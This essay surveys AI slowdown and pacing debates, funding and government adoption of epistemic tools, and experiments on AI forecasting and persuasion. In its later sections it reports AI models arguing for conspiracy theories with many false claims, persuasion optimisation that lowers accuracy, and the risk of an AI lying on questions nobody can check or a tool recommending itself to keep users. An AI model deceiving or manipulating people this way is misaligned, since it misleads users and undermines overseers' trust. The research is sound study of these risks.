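A company with a four-month lead can delay the frontier by six weeks on its own. If it pauses for a year, it delays the frontier by only four months, because its rival then takes the lead. A company that isn't in the lead can't delay the frontier by pausing. Short delays therefore don't need consensus, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2025 argument, but long ones do.

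OpenAI's pauses also came after its systems had caused harm. The company had its own reasons to stop, since it could hardly keep training agents it couldn't contain. A company would have much less reason to pause over a danger that falls mainly on outsiders or appears only once it is too late. Labs also still face the "prisoner's dilemma" in the Axios headline, in which each would prefer that all of them slow down but expects to lose by slowing down alone.

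### How large a lead is enough

The same limit applies to countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" of US companies over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If the US slows by more than its lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake it. Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible.

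In an October article for Forethought, Avi Parrack argued that the US could slow AI research without endangering its lead. He calls this pacing: running the research below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the computing power that companies use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. He assumes that pacing would be good for safety and examines only its effect on the US lead.

Parrack's main point is that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which he considers more important than being a few months ahead in research. A leading US lab has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. Those figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, a US lab could move half its computing power from research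 to safety and security and still work about 1.3 times as fast as its rival. It could move about 70% before the two worked at the same speed.

Parrack also thinks pacing might cause little delay overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. One company's bad year is weak evidence that a steadier pace would be as fast as rushing. His argument about security is stronger. If a foreign government can steal a model's weights, the lead could suddenly disappear, so time spent securing the labs helps protect it.

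The figures are uncertain. 80,000 Hours puts the US advantage in computing power at about 16 to 1, which would make Parrack's case easier to make. Both comparisons favour the US only while export controls keep working. Anthropic argues that lack of computing power is what holds back China's talented labs, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in those controls.

A slowdown might also slow the labs that follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from US progress. They train on the outputs of US models, copy methods that already work and sometimes obtain secrets. If US companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait longer for something to copy. The rival in the formula above would therefore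 slow down too, and the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk concludes that the US may not need an agreement with China before it regulates AI.

Qian doubts that any of these numbers will settle the matter. When she asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and their policies seemed to assume that a bigger lead is always better. She thinks fear of losing the race makes people overreact to signs of Chinese success. If she is right, a plan to get ahead first could postpone a slowdown forever.

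LawAI makes nearly the opposite argument to Amodei's. If the two countries are roughly level, each has to take seriously the possibility of losing and being permanently dominated by the other, so both should be less willing to keep racing. The two arguments suit different kinds of slowdown, because a large lead makes it safer to slow down alone, while near parity gives both countries a reason to slow down together. A government that spends years widening its lead may therefore be making a joint slowdown harder.

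### Slowing down with the help of the tools

Parrack's kind of pacing would leave companies free to use their existing models, so people could keep building forecasting, negotiation and verification tools while research on more powerful AI slowed. A general halt to AI development would delay the tools too.

Fist, Khan and colleagues go further. They want governments to define in advance when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Past that threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing some uses of AI while speeding up others would outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulated badly, so they recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger never appeared.

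One of these is faster work on verifying agreements. The full report from IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, also recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. An AI inspector might check compliance with a limit on research computing power, but it would have to be ready before the limit was needed. Fist and colleagues warn that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now.

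## Would the tools arrive in time without extra effort?

An AI inspector that has to be ready before a treaty is only worth rushing if it would otherwise be late. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the reader who preferred a 5% share of the field to Forethought's 30% doubted that most of the tools would be late. The reader expected businesses to build most epistemic and coordination tools anyway, because politicians want to know which policies will be popular, academics want to know which papers will replicate, and companies would pay for help with negotiating mergers. The reader thought people who worry about existential risk should mainly help to automate research on AI safety, governance and strategy, where companies have less reason to invest.

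The reader thought these people were also unusually well placed to do that. They had already done much of the relevant research, so their notes and drafts could train an automated researcher, and they could tell it which of its results were good. Collecting the data would take little work, because most organisations keep their old documents and would only have to agree to share them when needed. Contractors could design the interfaces.

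One of the paper's authors agreed that markets for epistemic and coordination tools would eventually exist, but said that getting the tools slightly earlier could still matter. The author also doubted that the most useful versions would be among the most profitable. The same objection also applies to automated safety research, since whoever is leading the AI race has an obvious interest in it. The most useful training data might come from outside the field, such as from people who negotiate between governments. The reader largely agreed, but thought forecasting AI might be easier to misuse than some of the other tools.

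The point about safety research seems only partly right. A leading company will pay to make its AI follow instructions, because customers want that. It has less reason to pay for safety measures that mainly protect people who aren't its customers.

Epistemic tools divide in a similar way. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call from a large philanthropic funder for work on AI forecasting and reasoning, predicted that AI companies would reduce glaring errors, such as invented court cases, without outside help, but that subtler errors and biases would remain because they don't hurt sales. Likewise, companies will probably build a forecasting tool that predicts next quarter's sales, but they may never test it on the risk of an engineered pandemic.

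### How an early start can come to nothing

In the appendices to the 2025 paper, Forethought describes several "futility dynamics" that could stop outside effort from making a lasting difference.

Investors may already have funded the best ideas for a profitable tool, leaving few gaps for newcomers to fill.

Outside effort can also displace other people's work. If a charity releases a free negotiation tool, a start-up working on something similar may give up. Unless the charity keeps funding its tool, progress then falls back to the level the market would have reached.

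Later builders may be able to copy the work with very little effort. A team could spend a year on software that AI could write in an afternoon two years later. People would have had the tool earlier, but the lead would not last.

Finally, the work can become obsolete, as scaffolding often does.

Forethought still thinks a speed-up is valuable if it comes at a crucial time or leads to further progress. For example, a fact-checker that starts collecting users' corrections a year early has an extra year of data to learn from.

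Besides choosing tools that the market neglects, builders can favour work that AI will be slow to take over, such as experiments that must wait for living things to grow. They can aim for results soon, while they can still predict what AI systems will be like. They can also show that a tool works and let companies copy it.

### A forecaster and a treaty inspector

An example with invented numbers shows how much a tool's arrival time depends on demand. Suppose a forecasting system and a treaty-inspection tool would each take 24 person-years to build. Twelve people are already working on the forecasting system, because banks and insurers want to buy it. One person is working on the inspection tool, whose only likely customers are a few governments. A foundation can pay for six more people to work on either one.

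| | Forecaster | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish without the extra people | 24 months | 24 years |
| Time to finish with them | 16 months | 3 years 5 months |
| Time gained | 8 months | More than 20 years |
| Time gained if AI makes everyone ten times as productive after the first year | Less than 1 month | About 2 years |

The eight-month gain on the forecaster could easily shrink or stop mattering. If the foundation's project led four of the original twelve people to leave, the gain would fall to about three and a half months. If AI made programming ten times as fast after the first year, the gain would be less than a month, because the commercial team would finish almost immediately. And if a general-purpose assistant could forecast just as well by month 15, nobody would need the forecaster that the foundation helped to finish in month 16.

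The inspector gains much more because almost nobody else is building it. But the two-year gain in the last row holds only if other people continue to ignore the inspector. Suppose a government assigned twelve people to it after the first year, with the same AI help. The inspector would be ready in about 14 months without the foundation and 13 months with it, so six people's work for a year would have gained about a month.

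For a neglected tool, then, the objection depends on whether a rich buyer will want it early enough. Governments might not want a treaty inspector until they were already discussing a treaty, when even a month's delay could be harmful. The calculation also leaves out the time rival governments would need to examine the inspector and agree to let it in, which twelve extra programmers wouldn't shorten by much.

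### When building is no longer the hard part

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought writes that the main obstacle to good epistemic tools around 2024 was the quality of the underlying AI models. By 2026, it writes, the models were good enough for many useful tools, and it was fairly confident that several could already work well if someone put in the effort to develop them. This is evidence against the view that the market quickly fills every gap, although low demand could also explain why nobody had built them.

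Development effort will matter less as AI takes over product design, programming and experiments, and three other obstacles will become more important:

- **Computing power.** Automated researchers need it to run experiments and perhaps to train specialised models, so the best tools may come from whoever has the most money.
- **Adoption and trust.** People tend to adopt tools they trust and to trust tools that many others have adopted, so early products can shape what everyone relies on later.
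- **Ground truth.** An automated developer needs some independent way to tell whether a change has made the tool better, which is hard to find in fields such as philosophy. People can judge such cases, but their time will make up more of the cost as everything else gets cheaper.

These changes weaken the case for writing code now, unless people need the tool soon, and strengthen the case for work that takes human time however good AI becomes. Forethought suggests collecting people's judgements about what wise decisions look like, or recording the discussions of researchers whose work someone may later want to automate. For forecasting, it suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers can test them fairly on later events.

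The argument for starting early is particularly strong for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement and subject knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible groups are more likely to have. They may lose that advantage once computing power alone is enough to build one, because a propagandist could then make an equally polished tool.

They benefit from that advantage only if users stay with them, but the same loyalty could protect a bad tool that arrived early. Forethought replies that some tool will arrive first anyway, and that it might be worse if the people most worried about misplaced trust didn't compete. This seems right as long as those people are willing to let outsiders inspect their tool as closely as any other.

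People might not trust even an honest tool. Commenting on the 2026 design sketches, a reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that half the public would think a perfectly neutral system leaned left and the other half that it leaned right. The reader proposed building a new language model for these tools and publishing all its training data. This would help people investigate suspected bias, but it would be expensive, and few users would look at the data.

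Once computing power matters most, a small charity may be able to make the first useful version of a tool but not the best one. Forethought suggests that groups with good incentives and little money could instead publicly evaluate other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own and would give richer developers a reason to improve theirs.

### What people have built and funded

The most direct attempt to get people to build such tools was the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. It offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend twelve weeks, from July to October 2025, developing pilot versions of epistemic and coordination tools with advice from experts. Several projects continued afterwards, according to the newsletter reply mentioned earlier.

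FLF followed this with *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, a competition to find reliable ways of using AI to build knowledge bases about real cases. It set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. On 1 October 2026 it announced that it had awarded more than $200,000 and was still investing in the area.

The fellowship and competition show that modest sums can attract builders, which partly answers Acelas's complaint that it was hard to move people into this work. They are much weaker evidence that anyone will use what the builders make when making important decisions.

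A larger source of money has become less certain. Coefficient Giving planned to award about $8 million to $10 million through its call for proposals, usually in grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. It stopped accepting proposals in early February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

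Some money was still available. In March, a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, listed AI for epistemics and forecasting among the subjects on which Coefficient Giving would fund programmes and events (*Coefficient Giving*, 2026). One forum commenter was glad the Forecasting Fund had closed but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027.

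Other funders have shown interest in parts of the agenda. Foresight Institute asks in its *Request for Proposals* for tools that automate research and forecasting, and favours open-source work and prototypes that people can improve quickly. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* includes work on how people and AI agents can cooperate and monitor each other. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, will spend mainly on technical AI safety and governance and treats forecasting as a supporting field. Its priorities are closer to those of the forum reader who expected the market to build most epistemic tools.

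Charitable funding for these tools therefore seems to be small and unstable, which supports Forethought's claim that they are neglected. But a funder that had thought carefully about AI forecasting and reasoning chose to support fewer projects than it first planned. Anyone asking for more money should therefore be able to explain what their tool would offer that existing commercial products don't.

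### Slow adoption in government

Some of these tools won't do much good unless governments use them, and AI companies can't sell them to governments that aren't ready to buy. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) collected signs that the US federal government was falling behind in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public employees reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that might oversee AI companies or respond to a pandemic were much further behind.

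Vaintrob expected the gap to grow. Agencies have trouble hiring technical staff and replacing old computer systems, and officials who try something new take a risk for little reward. And when AI progress accelerates, an organisation that stays a year behind falls further behind in ability.

She thought it would be risky for agencies to adopt everything as quickly as possible. Hasty adoption could let whoever controlled an AI system gain influence over the government, or put unreliable software in charge of dangerous work. But she thought long delays made hasty adoption more likely, because a government that had ignored AI for years might rush to install it during a crisis. Gradual adoption would give agencies time to train staff and find mistakes while the stakes were lower.

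More recent data show rapid growth from a low starting point. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 reported uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the increase. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage of development was known were still pilots or at an earlier stage. Large agencies accounted for 76% of all reported uses, while eleven small agencies reported a total of 60.

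Many of these systems do routine office work, so the total is weak evidence of whether ministers and senior officials get better advice. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. Brookings also found that the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025, after a hiring drive under the previous administration.

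Vaintrob suggested building some capacity outside government, including emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow in a crisis. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* replied that officials would still have to approve and buy outsiders' tools and train staff to use them, which might take as long as developing the tools inside government. This seems largely right, so outside builders should probably get their tools approved and occasionally used well before anyone depends on them.

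### How much time is left

AI companies' own measurements suggest that they have automated a substantial part of their research, though far from all of it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention.

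Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The rise is striking, but the measure depends on what counts as leading work and on whether an AI system can judge that fairly.

The effect on the overall pace of research appears much smaller. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace, according to its September system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because even if Claude completed 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, and research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to complete half the work instantly.

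An independent test also found that AI agents were much better at engineering than at producing good research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, but they suggest that AI could write most of the code for an epistemic tool before it could reliably decide what the tool should do.

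OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, seventeen months after October 2026. That date could easily slip, since a company's target is weak evidence about when it will succeed. But seventeen months is a reasonable period to plan for, because some of the slowest preparations take longer than that.

Brookings notes that US agencies begin preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, so work on the 2028 budget would have begun around April 2026. An agency that first thought of buying a forecasting system in October 2026 might have to wait for the 2029 budget, which starts in October 2028, seven months after OpenAI's target date. The government's Technology Modernization Fund offers more flexible money and has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, but critics say it is hard to apply for. A team that expects to sell to government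 may need to start the paperwork before it has finished the tool.

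## Do the tools make people's judgement more accurate?

The case for epistemic tools assumes that they make people's judgement more accurate. If they don't, a government could buy a forecasting system in good time and still make no better decisions. Researchers can test this assumption much better for some tools than for others. They can check many forecasts against events within months, and fact-checkers can assess most of the factual claims in a political argument. Tools for philosophy are harder to test because there is no agreed way to grade the answers, and so are tools for planning the next twenty years, because the results won't be known until then.

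### Forecasts that events can settle

Researchers often grade forecasters by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

AI forecasters started badly. In 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% on questions from a live tournament, according to the short history in *Foresight Arena* (2026). Models did better in the early results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions and where lower scores are better. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121, while leading models scored about 0.122 if they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 if they couldn't. Some of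 the models' apparent skill therefore came from the crowd's forecasts.

By November 2025 the gap had narrowed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. On three sets of questions, the superforecasters scored 0.074, 0.111 and 0.115, while the best AI systems on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 0.107, 0.133 and 0.145. The superforecasters' scores are based on the median of about eight people's answers to each question, which is harder to match than a typical individual's answers. However, the paper calls ForecastBench a relatively easy benchmark.

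Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists, because these comparisons use few questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the original ForecastBench comparison used 200 questions, with each person answering 20. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a combination of the best AI systems with about ten experts on around 100 questions. If, for illustration, the difference between two forecasters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, 100 questions would measure the average difference only to within about 0.03 either way. The early gap between superforecasters and the public was smaller than that.

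A system's score doesn't show how much it helps the people who consult it, since they may ignore or misread its forecasts. But they can benefit without trusting it completely. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, the AI forecasts 80%, and an official thinks the chance is 40%. On average, her Brier score will be 0.16 worse than the AI's. If she moves halfway, to 60%, the difference falls to 0.04, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. That gives her three-quarters of the benefit of deferring completely. If she was right and the AI was wrong, moving halfway would worsen her score by 0.04 on average, and deferring completely would worsen it by 0.16. This is a good reason to give a new forecaster some weight without deferring to it completely. Leaderboards don't measure whether real officials would do that, so it has to be tested in experiments on people.

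In its article on automating the development of epistemic tools, Forethought expects the difficulty of checking answers to hinder forecasting less than other fields. The exception is very long-range forecasting, where the right answers would take too long to learn. Forethought also mentions that widely trusted forecasts could cause the events they predict. For example, a prediction that a bank will collapse might lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

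### Correcting false beliefs

In the experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited as a hopeful sign, people named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 then argued against it, replying to the reasons they had given. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

The same researchers have since run two experiments to find out why it works, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The 2,193 American participants all thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. In the first experiment, conversations with GPT-4 reduced average confidence from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. In the second, GPT-5.2 reduced it from 80.5 to 65.9, while people who talked to an AI about something unrelated changed by only 1.4 points. These reductions are about 14% and 18% of the starting belief, slightly less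 than in the original experiment.

The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by a similar amount when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, when they saw the exchange as a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long. It fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. The experiment was too small to detect differences smaller than about half the full effect, so tone and length may still matter somewhat. But evidence seems to account for most of the effect, which counts against the sceptics' view that people hold such beliefs for reasons that facts can't address.

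Among people who began the second experiment thinking their theory was probably true, 23% of those who discussed it ended up thinking it was probably false, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed something else. Most believers became less sure but still believed their theory. Researchers also paid the participants, and the most committed believers may never start such a conversation on their own.

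The second experiment is also relevant to tools such as Community Notes, which don't involve a conversation. A single message responding to the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. This suggests that written corrections can work without a conversation, but a public note can't address each reader's reasons, so it would probably have less effect. A note's ratings show whether readers across the political spectrum found it helpful, but readers can like a note that doesn't make their beliefs more accurate.

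Corrections are most urgent just after an event, when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI conversations lasting about seven minutes reduced people's confidence in new conspiracy theories and their suspicion of a cover-up. But the conversations seem to correct particular mistakes without making people much better at avoiding others. After discussing theories about the killing of Charlie Kirk, participants were no less inclined to see a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting. Their belief in other popular theories fell by 3.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

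### When the AI argues for the falsehood

A persuasive tool makes people better informed only if it moves them towards the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for what is true. Nearly 4,000 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory.

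The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o gave much the same result. The table shows the results for each model when the researchers told it to argue for the theory. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false.

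| Model | Average change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite the researchers' instructions. The other three recent models mostly followed the instructions, so such a safeguard is possible but not standard.

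Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less useful for misleading people and hardly affected its ability to correct them. Suppose that, when the AI argues for the truth, false belief falls by *d* points on average, and that when it argues for a falsehood, false belief rises by *b* points. If everyone has one conversation, the two effects cancel out when the share of conversations that argue for the truth is

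q = b / (b + d)

With the unguarded model, *q* is about 53%, so people would end up worse informed unless the model argued for the truth in more than half of all conversations. When the model is instructed to be accurate, *b* is 4.6 and *d* is 11.0, and *q* falls to about 29%. Whether the technology leaves the public better or worse informed therefore depends heavily on its default settings and on who uses it, and can't be predicted from its persuasive power alone.

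Even with the accuracy instruction, belief still rose by 4.6 points, partly because the model could mislead people with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. For example, a text could accurately describe a minister's meetings with a donor but falsely suggest a bribe. A fact-checker that examines one claim at a time would approve it.

Some of the results were more hopeful. In the first experiment, 16% of people shifted their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. When the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had an AI rebut the false claims, their belief fell below its starting level. Outside an experiment, though, people misled by a chatbot are unlikely to receive such a correction.

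In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after conversations in which a model argued against it, and rose by less than nine points with any of the models after conversations in which the model argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of AI-made falsehoods. Participants did not actually publish the posts, because asking them to would have been unethical.

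### Persuasion by volume

Unlike conspiracy theories, most political questions don't have a fairly clear right answer, but factual claims about them can still be right or wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

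The models that supplied the most information were the most persuasive. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual raised agreement by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Larger models were also more persuasive, but extra training could matter more than size. After training aimed at persuasion, a small model that could run on a laptop did as well as a version of GPT-4o.

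About 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce dozens of facts runs out of good ones. If so, a tool could keep much of its accuracy by making somewhat fewer claims, but it would be less persuasive than rivals that put volume ahead of accuracy.

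In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and several of the same researchers then compared AI with expert human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The canvassers shifted views by 6.9 points, and AI by 5.9 points more. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI increased the amount people gave to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

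The AI won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them.

The listeners could hardly tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much listeners felt the other party had lied. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. This suggests that many users wouldn't know which models were honest, so they may not choose honest models even when they have the choice.

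Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. There was no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect on most people's politics, but many people now talk to AI every week, and nobody has measured the effect of a year of such conversations.

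### Where nobody can check the answer

Developers have made AI much better at mathematics and coding partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works because a computer can check a proof or run code. No comparable check exists for a theory of consciousness or a plan for relations between great powers.

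Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, thinks this will leave the most important subjects behind. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* summarises his view: AI is skewed even more than people towards short tasks with easily checked answers, and is even worse at philosophy. A LessWrong commenter raised the same objection to Forethought's article on the good, the bad and the ugly. The commenter could not trust an AI to judge whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field were reasonable, and saw little sign of improvement. The commenter also thought AI was getting better at manipulating people, because flattery gets quick feedback too.

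In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden gave other reasons why AI might improve at building technology faster than at understanding the world. Technology is more modular and easier to model mathematically, while understanding the world often means combining messy evidence from many fields and allowing for political bias. There are exceptions on both sides, but the pattern is worrying because new technology creates many of the dangers that better understanding is supposed to help with.

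One reply to the commenter was that AI models are weak at monitoring their own reasoning but have been improving, and that developers are trying several ways to speed this up. Another, also in the comments on Forethought's newsletter, was that most of the work of finding out what is true is clerical. It consists of tracing claims to their sources, seeing which arguments depend on which evidence and collecting the best points on each side, and AI can do much of it without deep insight. This seems right, and it means the case for tools such as provenance tracing still holds, although tracing sources cannot show whether a digital mind is conscious. The same reader thought that a larger part of the problem was getting people to want accurate beliefs, particularly when they feel threatened and turn to their own group for safety.

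A more ambitious plan is to develop AI that reasons very well where people can check it, and then trust it where they can't. A Forethought reader objected that the right way to reason may differ between questions people can check and questions they can't. One counterexample refutes a proposed theorem, but people faced with an apparent counterexample to an ethical principle sometimes keep the principle and decide that their intuition was wrong. A system trained on proofs might never learn when that is reasonable. Training on checkable problems might also make models worse at open-ended ones, in which case the best model for philosophy might be a version that developers saved before that training had finished.

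### How a tool could mislead everyone

Forethought worries that when people can't check a tool's answers, a powerful tool could steer them away from the truth without their noticing. It calls this epistemic misalignment, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Developers want a tool that clarifies difficult questions, but they can't measure that, so they train it to produce answers that people find clarifying. The training then rewards anything that makes an answer feel clarifying, including confidence and elegance, whether or not the answer is right.

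In 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that generated at least a dozen possible replies, predicted how far each would move the listener and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. On open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The researchers hadn't asked for less accuracy, and they noticed the loss only because they could check the claims. On a philosophical question, they would have seen the gain in persuasion but missed the loss of accuracy.

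One possible remedy is to have AI judge the answers, but then its verdicts need checking too. Suppose the first AI judge has a subtle bias that distorts 1% of its verdicts, and each new judge learns from the last. After five generations, the bias will distort about 0.03% of verdicts if each generation halves it, but nearly 8% if each generation increases it by half. Without an independent way to check the answers, nobody can tell which is happening.

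Mistakes could have very large consequences. For example, Forethought suggests that people might hand the universe over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or mistreat digital minds that are. This could happen even if no AI system sought power, but a system that did would do best to lie about the questions that nobody can check.

### Why people might stay with it

Trust lock-in happens when people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust, in a way that keeps better tools out. Trust in a tool leads more people to adopt it, and wider adoption leads more people to trust it. This does no harm if the tool is good, but someone with an agenda could build one that only looks neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool would arrive early, and that its owners would have commercial reasons to make it praise itself and disparage its rivals.

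Suppose 10% of a tool's users reconsider each year whether to keep using it, and 80% of those ask the tool for advice. If it always recommends itself, only 2% of users will leave each year, even if a rival is plainly better, and 82% will still be using it after ten years. If everyone who reconsidered made an independent comparison and left, only 35% would remain.

Using the tool may not be enough to break the loop. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people's trust in AI rose whether the AI had misled or informed them. In the first experiment, it rose slightly more among those who were misled, but in an analysis combining all four experiments, it rose slightly more among those who were informed. People who trusted AI more at the start were also easier to persuade in either direction. But people who used AI often were harder to persuade, so familiarity might give some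 protection.

### Which remedies researchers have tried

Forethought's main answer to trust lock-in is to make tools open to inspection, with records that outsiders can use to settle disputes about how a tool reached its conclusions. This is still largely a proposal, and the inspectors would have to be people users already trust. Finnveden suggested having groups with different political loyalties examine the same system, or train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the answers agree. Agreement between rivals would be persuasive, unless their systems had learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

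Independent evaluation has gone further. ForecastBench compares forecasters on equal terms. The persuasion researchers have shown that automated fact-checking at scale is practical, since their system's accuracy ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. The comparison of Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.2 is close to what a public honesty rating would need, although it tested the models only once, on one kind of falsehood.

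Counting false claims would miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. Finnveden proposed a better test, which is to ask people factual questions about a subject after they have discussed related topics with an AI. If they do worse than people who haven't had the conversation, the AI is probably misleading them. He also suggested checking whether a model contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. Tests like these would measure accuracy directly, which most persuasion experiments don't.

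Researchers have also had some success changing the models themselves. The instruction to use only accurate arguments worked reasonably well, and GPT-5.2 did even better without it. In the 2025 study, training open-source models on examples of successful conversations raised the accurate share of their claims by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. But refusing to argue for falsehoods only helps if the model correctly judges what is false. Models can do this fairly reliably for theories about the moon landing, but would be much less reliable on a new scandal that was real.

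For philosophy and long-range strategy, the remedies are mostly research ideas. One is to run experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth. Another is "scalable oversight", which would let people check a difficult argument by breaking it into parts and testing a sample of them. Forethought also suggests looking for ways AI could improve by competing against itself, provided there is good reason to think the side closer to the truth would win. It says it doesn't yet have a clear picture of what the solutions look like.

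## Do coordination tools favour cooperation or collusion?

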